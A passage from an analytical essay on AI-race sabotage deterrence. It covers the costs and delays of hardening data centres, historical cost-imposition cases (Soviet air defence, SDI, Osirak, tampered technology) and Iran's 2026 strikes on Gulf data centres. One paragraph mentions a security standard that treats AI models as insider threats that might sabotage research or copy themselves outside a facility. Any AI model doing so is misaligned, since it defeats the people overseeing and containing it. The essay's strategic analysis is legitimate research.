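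AI companies already spend on a scale similar to these costs. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres. If Nevo's "tens of billions" means $30 billion, it is about 4 per cent of that year's total. A $300 billion underground project is about 41 per cent, or roughly 10 per cent a year if the racer spreads the spending over four years.

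The comparison overstates the money available to the racer, because no single project controls the budgets of all four companies. It also overstates the cost of hardening, because the $300 billion includes chips and other equipment that are not part of hardening. The figures suggest that a government-backed project could afford to protect itself, while a single company might struggle to pay for the most expensive kinds of protection.

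The threatener still seems to do well on the cost-imposition ratio, but the ratio overstates the cost of the threat when it counts money the racer would have spent anyway. If the threatener spends $1 billion on an operation and the racer spends $30 billion on a facility that can resist it, the ratio is 30. Without the threat, the racer would still have built some kind of data centre and needed much of the same security against thieves.

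### How long a loss of computing power lasts

Money that goes to hardening cannot buy chips, so the racer has less computing power for training. The resulting delay depends on how fast computing power is growing. Suppose it grows fivefold a year and the racer diverts a share f of it, or of the money that would have bought it. The racer then has a fraction (1 − f) of what it would otherwise have had. It would have had that amount anyway at an earlier date, and the gap between the two dates is the delay:

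delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ln 5

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Slower growth makes the delay longer, as the table shows for computing power that only doubles each year.

| Share diverted | Delay if computing power grows fivefold a year | Delay if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 days | 55 days |
| 30% | 81 days | 188 days |
| 50% | 157 days | 365 days |

A project that diverts 10 per cent of its resources to defence every year stays a constant 24 days behind where it would have been, as long as growth continues at the same rate. If growth slows because chips or electricity become scarce, the same diversion causes a longer delay.

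The formula also shows that dispersal limits the delay an attack causes. If a racer divides its chips equally among ten sites and an attack destroys one, it loses 10 per cent of its computing power and falls about 24 days behind. If it has only two sites, it loses half and falls 157 days behind. These estimates assume that the surviving sites can carry on without the missing one, which may not be true of a training run that uses all of them at once.

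### How long slower research lasts

The delay from friction in daily work does accumulate. If security procedures make research 20 per cent slower, the racer does only 9.6 months' work in a year, so it loses 2.4 months each year and 7.2 months over three years. After four months, the lost time equals the delay from diverting 10 per cent of its computing power, and after about 26 months it equals the delay from diverting 50 per cent.

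The figure of 20 per cent is an assumption, not a measurement. RAND's experts disagreed widely in 2024 about how burdensome the strictest measures would be. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to model weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether limiting the rate at which data can leave a system would hardly affect legitimate work or severely damage it. It is easier to say how large the friction must be to matter. Over a single year, it must slow research by more than about 7 per cent to cause more delay than a 10 per cent diversion, and by more than about 22 per cent to cause more delay than a 30 per cent diversion.

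The calculation also attributes all progress to researchers, although some of it comes from having more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, a gain of roughly 2.8-fold a year. If computing power grows fivefold a year, better methods provide about 39 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Friction that slows the search for better methods by 20 per cent, but doesn't slow the growth in computing power, then delays the project by about 0.9 months a year instead of 2.4.

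A loss of computing power also matters less on this view, as long as methods keep improving at their usual rate. The delay from a 10 per cent diversion falls from 24 days to about 15, and friction exceeds it after roughly six months. But a 50 per cent diversion still causes a delay of about 95 days, which friction would take more than three years to match. Friction is therefore the larger source of delay only if the racer diverts a modest share of its resources. Judging by the spending figures, a modest share is more likely, at least for a racer that does not try to bury everything.

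Hardening could become easier once AI systems do most of the research, because a project would depend less on people who need vetting or object to living in a desert. It may also use AI to review code and screen data more quickly. However, the Task Force's standard also treats AI models as possible insider threats that might sabotage research or copy themselves outside the facility, so the project would have to restrict and monitor them too.

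Friction from security and construction delays matter more than money under four assumptions. The first three are that computing power keeps growing quickly, that hardening takes only a modest share of it, and that security slows research noticeably for a year or more. The fourth, which applies only to construction delays, is that the racer waits for protected buildings instead of working in exposed ones.

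A rational racer might not accept so much friction. In the earlier calculation of how much protection is worth, a racer that saw a 10 per cent chance of losing three years would accept a delay of only 1.4 months. A 20 per cent slowdown in research would cause that much delay in seven months. A racer that put the chance of attack at 50 per cent could tolerate the same slowdown for three years.

### Starting before the protection is needed

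A racer can avoid much of the delay by preparing early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the group aims to enable American laboratories to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The 2026 standard sets the target at six months, with the hope of making this possible by 2028 or 2029. It focuses on facilities, chips and other items that take a long time to add. Nevo similarly argues that developing these options does not itself slow AI progress, because a laboratory can wait to use them until it has to.

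Consider a racer that expects to begin an intelligence recursion in 24 months and needs 36 months to build a secure facility. If it starts building now, it must either delay the recursion by a year or begin without protection. If it had started building a year ago, it would not have to wait. It could also apply the most restrictive procedures only in the last six months. If those procedures slow work by 20 per cent, it would lose 1.2 months' work instead of 4.8 over the full 24 months.

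Early warning therefore helps the racer, whereas a late threat forces it to choose between a long delay and serious exposure to sabotage. This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal that states discuss well in advance what would provoke sabotage. Such talks may make a crisis less likely, but if they fail, the racer will have had longer to prepare.

A rival's AI companies may not prepare for sabotage. Nevo points out that a company that spends heavily on security when its domestic competitors don't can lose ground to them, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any laboratory reaches SL5. A threatener's rival could then be unprepared at the most important moment because of commercial competition, not because of anything the threatener did.

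### What the laboratories gave up for security in 2026

Two recent decisions show laboratories giving up some development work to improve security. Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, where that work did not meet strengthened security controls. Anthropic reassigned about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

OpenAI lost time by pausing work, but work that met the new requirements could continue, so the project as a whole may have been delayed by less than the length of the pause. Anthropic lost the other work that its engineers would have done. 150 engineers would be a tenth of the engineers at a laboratory with 1,500, but only 3 per cent at one with 5,000. Some of the engineers' new work would also have been useful to customers even without a threat.

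The companies took these measures because of their own models' conduct and capabilities, not because a rival state threatened them. The measures are evidence that better security takes time and skilled people away from development, but not that a threat of sabotage would make a laboratory accept that loss. They may even reduce the effect of such a threat. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against misaligned AI overlap substantially with defences against hostile states, so a laboratory that has already built defences to contain its own models has fewer left to build when a rival threatens it.

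## Whether threats of attack slowed military rivals in the past

Older military rivalries offer a rough check on the claim that having to defend against sabotage burdens a rival. Four cases are useful: Soviet air defence against American bombers, the Soviet reaction to an American plan for missile defence, Iraq's nuclear programme after Israel bombed its reactor, and Soviet purchases of Western technology that American officials had reportedly sabotaged. For each case, it helps to know what the threat was, what the rival spent because of it, what the rival gave up to pay for that, and what evidence shows that the threat was the cause. The cause is usually the hardest to establish, because governments buy weapons for several reasons at once and keep most of those reasons secret.

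### The origins of cost imposition

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, wrote *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967) after a colleague, Frederic Scherer, said he could not see the logic of weighing a country's own costs against its enemy's. Scherer was right to question this, because if the Soviet Union wasted a billion dollars, the United States gained only if the money would otherwise have gone to something that threatened the United States. Any claim that imposing costs on a rival worked therefore depends on what the rival would have bought instead.

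Andrew Marshall, an analyst at RAND, made the idea part of a plan for a long rivalry. In the summary of his paper for the US Air Force, available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), he argued that the United States was in a prolonged arms race and should act like a strong competitor. It needed to work out what the two sides were really competing over and what it wanted from the competition. The paper remained classified until 2010.

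Marshall's idea took years to become policy. According to Mahnken's *Forging the Tools of 21st Century Great Power Competition* (2020), Marshall took it to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld in 1976, officials began to use it informally under President Carter, and the Reagan administration was the first to give it an office and a council. Even then it may have changed little. *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman, 2014) quotes a review of the Reagan initiative by David Andre, who found that it led to no decision by the defence secretary that bore directly on the long-term competition with the Soviet Union. Ekman also complains that histories of cost imposition mostly record successes, and that it is often unclear whether anyone intended those successes at the time.

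Ekman sets demanding conditions for success. The rival must believe it is competing in the area the threatener has chosen, or it will not respond and the threatener will have wasted its money. The response the threatener wants must be likely, and the other possible responses must not leave the threatener much worse off. The threatener should also hold back if its action could make a crisis less stable. It has to plan for three moves: its own action, the rival's reaction and its answer to that reaction. The Reagan administration's office planned these moves over 15 to 20 years.

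When comparing what each side spent, Ekman would also include secret programmes, supporting equipment and whatever else each side could have bought with the money. His example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made older designs obsolete and forced Germany to redesign its ships and widen the Kiel Canal. Some historians count this as a British victory in cost imposition. But Britain had the largest fleet of older ships. It retired 150 ships and replaced them with ships that cost as much as 30 per cent more than an earlier class, and at least one assessment found that the two countries devoted equal resources to the contest. By that assessment, the cost-imposition ratio (the rival's spending divided by the threatener's) was about one.

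Even a good ratio would have helped only if the rival reacted. McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, thought that each superpower's nuclear build-up necessarily triggered a reaction from the other. Mahnken thinks the relationship was far less mechanical. If he is right, the fact that both budgets rose is not enough to show that one drove the other.

### American bombers and Soviet air defence

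The United States threatened the Soviet Union with bombers that could fly in at low altitude and, later, with stealth aircraft. In January 1966 McNamara argued for buying bombers partly because of the costs they would impose on the Soviet Union. According to Ekman, the Soviet Union fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns, many radars and at least 15 major types of aircraft, several of them useful only for interception.

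By one estimate, the Soviet Union spent $120 billion on the missiles alone. Ekman compared this with his own estimate of $128 billion, in 1987 dollars, for the American bombers and the tankers that refuelled them. On these figures, the Soviet Union spent about 94 cents on missiles for every dollar the United States spent on bombers and tankers.

The Soviet figure leaves out guns, radars and interceptors, and the American one leaves out modernisation, crews, bases and operations. A given sum is also a heavier burden on a smaller economy. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, spending $120 billion burdened it as much as spending $240 billion would have burdened the United States, and the ratio of the burdens was nearly 1.9.

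The American total also includes the B-47 and the B-52, which were both out of production by the time McNamara made his argument. The United States had bought them to fight a war, regardless of their effect on Soviet budgets. If they were worth having anyway, using them to impose costs on the Soviet Union added almost no expense, and a ratio based on that added expense would be much higher. The same reasoning applies to a state whose cyber command can already sabotage data centres.

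It is less clear that the bombers caused the Soviet spending. Germany's invasion in 1941 had left Soviet leaders unusually anxious to protect their territory. They made air defence a separate branch of the armed forces, which had great influence and wanted the money, and Ekman accepts that they might have spent it whatever the United States did. Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus had noticed this preference for air defence when they studied long-term trends in Soviet military spending. It made the Soviet Union an inviting target for cost imposition, because a small threat might produce a large response, but it also makes the bombers' effect nearly impossible to prove.

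The table keeps Ekman's two figures fixed and shows how much the result depends on the share of the Soviet spending that the bombers caused.

| Share caused by the bombers | Soviet spending caused | Ratio to $128 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All | $120 billion | 0.94 |
| Half | $60 billion | 0.47 |
| A quarter | $30 billion | 0.23 |

Advocates of cost imposition care more about what the Soviet Union gave up than about how much it spent. They argue that if it spent money on air defence, it could not spend the same money on missiles or tanks to threaten the West. One aim of the Reagan initiative was to divert Soviet forces to less threatening purposes. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger claimed that American skill at hunting submarines had led the Soviet navy to concentrate on protecting waters near home instead of threatening the American coast.

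This argument works only if the military budget was more or less fixed. Ekman reports that Soviet military spending exceeded American spending by 50 per cent in the decade before the initiative, and that the Soviet Union gained a numerical lead in many kinds of weapon. It evidently paid for both air defence and a large offensive build-up. Without the bomber threat, it might have spent the money on an even larger offensive force, another kind of defence or the civilian economy.

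Ekman calls the case a "qualified success", which seems generous. He quotes another writer as saying that nobody had studied this contest in detail, least of all with Russian sources. The bombers probably raised Soviet costs somewhat, but there is no good evidence that they slowed the development of any Soviet weapon the United States feared.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme on defence against ballistic missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". It is an imperfect parallel to sabotage, because the United States was threatening to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, not to attack Soviet laboratories or factories. Soviet leaders suspected that the United States wanted to be able to strike first and then stop any surviving Soviet missiles. They had to find a way to keep their forces effective,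 much as a rival in an AI race would have to keep its project running under threat of sabotage.

Many people believe SDI helped to ruin the Soviet Union. Ekman writes that it appears to have prompted Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to admit that his country could no longer afford to compete. According to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, always felt it played some part in ending the Cold War. But most writing about SDI relies on American sources, a weakness that Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* also describes.

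The best evidence from the Soviet side comes from Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which uses official documents and notes kept by Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. These papers show little early alarm about the American missile defence programme. The commission that oversaw military industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none of them concerned the programme.

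The same papers also record a direct Soviet reaction to an American weapon. In November 1984 the United States tested a rocket, separate from SDI, that an aircraft could fire at satellites. Two weeks later the Soviet government approved a similar weapon, Kontakt. The industry justified Kontakt by arguing that the Soviet Union needed whatever the Americans had.

The large response to SDI came in July 1985, when the Soviet government approved two vast packages of research, one on ground-based missile defence and the other on weapons in space. Podvig found that very few of the projects were new and that the most expensive ones predated SDI by years. The space package included almost every Soviet launcher and satellite programme, among them the Mir space station, probably because the industry thought that an anti-SDI label would make funding more secure. The package's total cost therefore overstates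 how much SDI added to Soviet spending.

The threat did speed up some work. The government ordered an early launch of Skif, a space laser project that dated from 1976, but engineers still had no suitable laser and had to prepare a mock-up. The mock-up failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and work on the project stopped within months.

By then Soviet planners had found cheaper ways to respond. One programme was meant to help missiles get through American defences. It would shorten the time their engines burned, rotate them so that a laser could not heat one spot, or give each missile several second stages so that it became several targets. Another programme, Kontseptsiya-R, was meant to destroy the satellites on which the American system would depend. By Soviet estimates it would cost about 5 per cent as much as the 1985 package on ground-based defence, and less than 1 per cent as much as the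 package on space.

Podvig warns that figures for Soviet military costs are very unreliable, so he relied mainly on which weapons the engineers tested and deployed. Three projects to counter SDI had reached flight tests by 1990. The Soviet Union never carried out its plans to help its missiles penetrate the defences, because it meant to do so only if arms talks failed or the United States abandoned the treaty limiting missile defence. He concludes there is no evidence that SDI substantially increased the burden of Soviet military spending.

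Soviet leaders got much of their reassurance from plans they could carry out later, much as a racer could by preparing its protection early.

SDI did not divert the Soviet Union from offensive weapons either. It encouraged work on better missiles, including a gliding warhead that Russia tested again in 2004. In Podvig's view, it also made arms control harder and strengthened the people in Moscow who benefited from confrontation. Soviet leaders were more willing to reduce their missiles once they were confident they could defeat the American system. Confidence in a countermeasure therefore seems to have helped the talks more than fear did, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will push rivals towards inspection and negotiation.

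### Iraq after the attack on Osirak

Osirak was a nuclear reactor that Iraq bought from France. In April 1979 saboteurs, widely thought to be Israeli agents, damaged parts of it in a French warehouse, and in September 1980 Iranian aircraft bombed the site near Baghdad. Iraq continued the project despite both attacks. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared that Israel would stop any enemy from acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

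The attack destroyed the reactor, and the threat of more attacks gave Iraq a reason to hide its later work. Iraq switched from plutonium, which reactors produce, to enriching uranium, which it could do in buildings that were harder to recognise from the air.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack on Osirak led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme and forced it to take a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon.

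The best-known figures for the programme's growth come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected. He said the programme had 400 scientists and technicians and had cost $400 million when Israel attacked, and that it grew to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Former colleagues accused Hamza of exaggerating his own role, so his figures may be unreliable. They also cover ten years in which the Iraqi government had reasons besides the attack to want a nuclear weapon, including a long war with Iran.

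If the figures are even roughly right, a threatened programme can be both less efficient and more dangerous. Suppose the hidden route required three times as much work as the open one. A programme that worked four times as fast would still finish in three-quarters of the time. It would have spent heavily on secrecy and a slower method, as the burden claim predicts, but the threatener would be worse off.

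Not everyone agrees that Israel was worse off. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that the attacks on reactors in Iraq and later in Syria led to much longer postponements than technical delays alone would have caused. But it bases this on what happened after the attacks, which in Iraq included the 1991 Gulf War and years of international inspection that ended the programme after the bombing had failed to.

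Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Israel's bombing of the reactor substantially delayed Iraq, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. If so, after Israel destroyed the reactor, Iraq replaced an inefficient route to a bomb with an efficient one. A state threatening a rival's AI programme could make the same mistake as Israel if it misjudges which data centres matter.

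The dispute is about what Iraq would have done without the attack. If Iraq was already determined to build a weapon, losing the reactor and switching to a slower method probably delayed it. If it was undecided, as Braut-Hegghammer's findings suggest, there was no weapons programme to slow down, and the attack helped to create one.

INSS accepts that Israel's enemies learned to make attacks on nuclear sites more difficult, and Iran later buried an enrichment site inside a mountain. *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) treats the strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a warning about miscalculation. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* says that an attack may halt a programme temporarily, but that a state with advanced nuclear skills may respond by intensifying its efforts. This matters for AI because the countries most likely to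 race are those with the most skilled researchers, who could rebuild what they had lost.

### The faulty technology of the 1980s

In 1981 France told the United States that it had a source inside the KGB, Vladimir Vetrov, whose documents showed which Western technology the Soviet Union was trying to buy or steal. Gus Weiss, who worked on the White House's National Security Council staff, later wrote that he had proposed giving the Soviets the technology they wanted, but with hidden faults. In his account, flawed computer chips reached Soviet military equipment and defective plans disrupted chemical plants. Thomas Reed, who also worked at the White House, claimed in a 2004 memoir that altered software had caused a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline. A retired KGB officer from the region denied Reed's claim, and no public document confirms it.

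Reed thought the fear of faulty equipment hurt the Soviets more than the damage it did, because once their engineers knew that some of the equipment was bad, they could not trust the rest. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Soviet agencies acquired 1,000 items, 10 of them faulty. Each faulty item would do $5 million of damage, and checking any item would cost $200,000. The faults would then cost $50 million if nobody checked anything, but checking everything would cost $200 million.

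A well-informed buyer would not pay for the checks, though. Checking an item is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 4 per cent, because 4 per cent of $5 million is $200,000. In the example, the true rate is 1 per cent. Fear of sabotage therefore costs buyers more than sabotage itself only if they believe faults are at least four times as common as they are, or are too frightened to calculate whether checking is worthwhile. The threatener gains from their uncertainty, and a few discovered faults might be enough to create it.

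A secret operation to deceive buyers can do damage, but it doesn't frighten them until they discover it or somebody tells them. An open threat to tamper with a rival's chips would cause fear at once, though it would also show the rival where to look for sabotage.

Public sources do not show how much the Soviet Union spent on checking its purchases or what it gave up. If it did acquire less Western technology afterwards, fear of tampering may not have been the reason. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and other Western countries broke up Soviet networks that collected technology, which left fewer people to buy or steal it. The main accounts also come from Americans who had some part in the events and reason to be proud of them. The case makes it plausible that fear of tampering can be a heavy burden on a rival, but it does not show that the Soviet Union bore one.

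### What carries over to AI

None of the four cases shows a threat alone slowing the programme that the threatener most feared, though this may partly reflect a lack of records. Historians have had much evidence from the target's side only for SDI and Iraq, and in both cases it made the threat look less effective than its admirers had thought. The Soviet air defence archives, if opened, might show that the bomber threat did divert Soviet money from missiles, but SDI and Iraq give little reason to expect that.

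The rivals also seldom chose the wasteful responses that a threatener would hope for. The Soviet Union found cheap ways round missile defence, and Iraq built a larger programme that was harder to find. Air defence was costly, but it suited a powerful organisation that wanted the money. Part of a rival's government may welcome a threat. Soviet weapons designers used SDI to promote their own projects, and an AI company could similarly use a foreign threat to ask for subsidies, electricity or protection from regulators.

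The rivals in these cases were governments that ran their own weapons programmes. Private companies carry out most advanced AI development, so a foreign state may direct its threat at a government that does not own the data centres, rather than at the owners, who would have to pay for most of the protection. The owners may reasonably expect the armed forces to defend them. Until the government orders or pays for that protection, they can keep their money in research, and the threat causes hardly any delay.

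Private ownership also weakens the argument that money for defence must come out of money for offence. That argument was already doubtful for the Soviet Union, which increased spending on both. A company with willing investors can raise more capital to cover its security costs, and it can sell some of what it builds, whereas missile silos brought in no revenue. But a threat might also frighten investors away. Soviet ministries had no private investors, so none of the four cases tests this possibility.

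Past military contests also moved more slowly than an AI race might. The contest between bombers and air defence lasted for decades, and Iraq needed ten years to approach a weapon. If a threat makes a programme 5 per cent slower, the programme loses 15 months of work over 25 years, but only 1.2 months over a two-year AI race. A loss of 1.2 months could still matter a good deal between two AI projects that are only a few months apart, though it would hardly have mattered in the Cold War.

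Fast development also makes it easier to respond. The Soviet missile forces were in the middle of a modernisation cycle when SDI began, so any new countermeasures had to wait for the next generation of weapons, around the mid-1990s. AI companies build new data centres and replace their chips much more often, so they would not have to wait as long.

A state that threatens a rival's AI programme would have less time to correct a mistake. Under Ekman's approach, the state acts, watches how its rival responds and then adjusts. American planners expected to do this with the Soviet Union over many years. If an intelligence recursion takes only months, the state may see its rival's response too late to adjust.

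## How threats to data centres and chips changed AI building in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 Iran attacked some data centres in the Gulf and threatened others that it apparently never hit. This makes it possible to compare how attacks and threats affected AI projects in one region during one war. The comparison is imperfect because the owners of undamaged sites could see what had happened to neighbouring ones.

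### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI.

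AWS said the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water from firefighting did further harm (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). AWS divides its Emirati data centres into three zones so that if one fails, the others can keep running. The drones hit two of the zones. The third kept working, but some of its services were also disrupted (Goel, 2026, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*). Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region had outages, but the disruption did not spread worldwide.

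Repairs took much longer than the first announcements suggested. On 3 March AWS said recovery in the UAE was progressing. By 30 April it expected to need several more months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) counted 37 services still disrupted. In September, according to Pakistan Times' *Amazon Says Drone-Hit Data Centres in UAE and Bahrain Cannot Be Reactivated*, AWS said it could not reactivate several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. Customer data stored only in Bahrain was lost, and Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports permanent losses in the UAE as well. AWS was still repairing its other two Emirati sites and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, gave no completion date.

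The only figure for the cost is weak. A daily.dev summary of an Ars Technica article put the charges AWS had waived for customers at $150 million after two months. That excludes repairs and customers' own losses.

The losses in Bahrain may not all date from 1 March. Tom's Hardware reported further strikes there later in March and in early April. In July Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported that nobody had independently verified the claim. The Emirati sites are therefore a better guide to what a few drones can do, and two of them were still under repair more than six months after they were hit.

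Customers with copies of their data elsewhere recovered fastest. The Dubai-based company Careem moved its systems overnight, and most customers in the UAE eventually resumed work in other regions. An AI laboratory with backups would still need another large set of chips to continue training.

### The threats that followed

Soon after the first strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. On 31 March the IRGC named 18 companies. The best-known were all American, but the list in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* also includes G42, the Emirati company that leads the UAE's largest AI project. The IRGC set a deadline of the following evening and threatened to hit one of the companies' facilities for every further assassination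 in Iran.

In early April the IRGC released a video showing Stargate UAE from above. G42 is building the $30 billion data centre complex in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others. The IRGC said it would strike the complex if the United States attacked Iranian power plants (Thubron, 2026, *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center*).

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend a threat that a racer can escape by giving up its intelligence recursion. G42 had no such option, because Iran's conditions concerned American and Israeli military action. It could protect its data centres, build elsewhere or accept the risk. The Gulf case is therefore a poor test of whether a threat can make a racer stop, but it offers some evidence of what a threatened project spends and loses by carrying on.

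Iran may still have wanted to put economic and military pressure on the Gulf states. RUSI considers this one of three plausible motives for the strikes, along with disrupting daily life and learning whether the data centres supported enemy forces. Attacks on famous American companies could scare investors away from the Gulf and make its governments use up scarce air defence missiles.

### What changed at Stargate UAE

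Stargate UAE is the first part of a much larger campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a planned 5-gigawatt site, the largest of its kind outside the United States, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

By September 2026 Emirati officials were revising the plan. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on six unnamed people, reports that the single ten-square-mile campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The new design also includes drone and missile interceptors, signal-jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant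 concrete and extra power and cooling systems.

This is hardening on a large scale, but the threat to Stargate UAE probably did not prompt it. Officials began their review soon after Iran started firing at its neighbours, about a month before the video appeared. The site is also close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war, so anyone building there would have had to consider missiles even if Iran had never mentioned data centres. The campus might also have been hard to power from one place, since at full capacity it could use electricity equal to a quarter of current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

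The first phase shows no obvious delay. Before the September story, the developers expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026, and they still did in September, although the builders were adding some protection against air attack. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first phase as almost finished and quoted an executive at a state-owned AI company who said that work there "never stopped". An executive in his position would be unlikely to admit a delay, but the schedule so far supports his claim.

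The effect on the later phases is harder to judge, because the people who spoke to Reuters could not say how much the changes would cost or how long they would take, and G42 insisted that work on the campus was going to plan. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports an estimate from Larry Hall, whose company sells bunkers in Kansas. He said that an underground data centre takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground, and costs about twice as much per square foot. That is a much smaller delay than in the original MAIM proposal, which said building underground would take three to five times as long. Hall has an interest in making bunkers sound practical, and most of his clients want small ones.

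Dispersal may set the Emirates back less than it would a state racing to build superintelligence, which would care more about training. Large training runs are hard to split between sites, but a data centre that answers users' questions can work well on its own. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, says that the Gulf is attractive partly because it is close to users in South Asia. Signals travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back in 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. If the campus is mainly for serving such users, the Emirates can spread it out without losing much.

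OpenAI's part in the project has also moved slowly. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had still not signed a lease, although officials had expected it to take a fifth of the campus's capacity. The parties announced the project in May 2025, nine months before the war, so the war cannot explain the whole delay.

### Insurance, investment and location

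Insurance had the clearest change in price. Ordinary commercial policies exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports, citing an executive at the insurance broker Aon, that the annual price of $100 million of cover against war and terrorism had risen from $250,000 to $5 million, or from 0.25 to 5 per cent of the sum insured.

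Insurers also reduced the amount of cover they offered, which may matter more than the price for a large data centre. Before the war a developer could insure one property for up to $3 billion, but by April the limit was about $100 million. The owner of a $3 billion data centre could then insure only about a thirtieth of its value, whatever it was willing to pay. The owner would have to bear the rest of the loss unless somebody else, most likely a government, promised to do so.

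These figures date from 2 April, during the fighting and before a ceasefire. They also combine the effects of the war, the strikes and the threats. Hotels and oil facilities faced the same rise, so only part of it can be due to Iran's interest in data centres.

Pure Data Centre Group, a London company, paused its investment decisions across the Middle East after a missile or drone damaged one of its sites, according to *Drone strikes on data centers spook Big Tech, halting Middle East projects* (2026). The company called the pause temporary. The Next Web reported in late spring that other projects had also paused or were taking longer to approve. But Brookfield Asset Management, which was not among the 18 companies on the IRGC's list, confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead.

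| Project | What Iran did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AWS in the UAE and Bahrain | Hit it | Long outages, and the permanent loss of some sites and data |
| Pure Data Centre Group | Damaged one site | A temporary pause in investment decisions across the region |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Threatened it | Added protection, with no visible delay |
| Rest of the Emirati campus | Threatened its first phase | Probably many sites instead of one, some of them underground |
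| Brookfield's partnership in Qatar | Made no known threat against it by name | Going ahead |

In mid-March, Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that the war had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres, but that investors were taking more interest in Europe. Asia Society similarly expected companies to keep their existing sites in the Gulf but to make their next investments in safer places, such as Poland.

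Building data centres outside the Gulf hurts the region but does not necessarily slow AI. An American company that builds in Poland instead of Abu Dhabi may lose cheap electricity and some months of planning, but it still gets its computing power. G42 already had four times as much capacity in the United States as in the United Arab Emirates. A government racing to build superintelligence would be less free to put its main project in another country, so it would have to pay to protect it at home.

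The attacks may have helped Amazon's business. Its share price rose afterwards, and analysts suggested that customers would pay to keep their data in several places. If customers pay for the extra security, Amazon doesn't have to take money from its research to fund it.

### Whether Iran's threats worked

Several analysts expect the danger to raise the cost of data centres permanently. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks such attacks will become more common as AI becomes more important, and not only in the Middle East. Data centres are large and easy to see, and an attacker can shut one down by destroying some of the cooling equipment outside. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said that continuing to build in the Middle East might mean "missile defense on data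 centers".

*Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026), in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, presents the redesign as a victory for Iran. But the article relies on the Reuters story, which reports that the first phase is still going ahead. Officials have yet to settle the revisions, which would move the later data centres to other parts of the country rather than cancel them.

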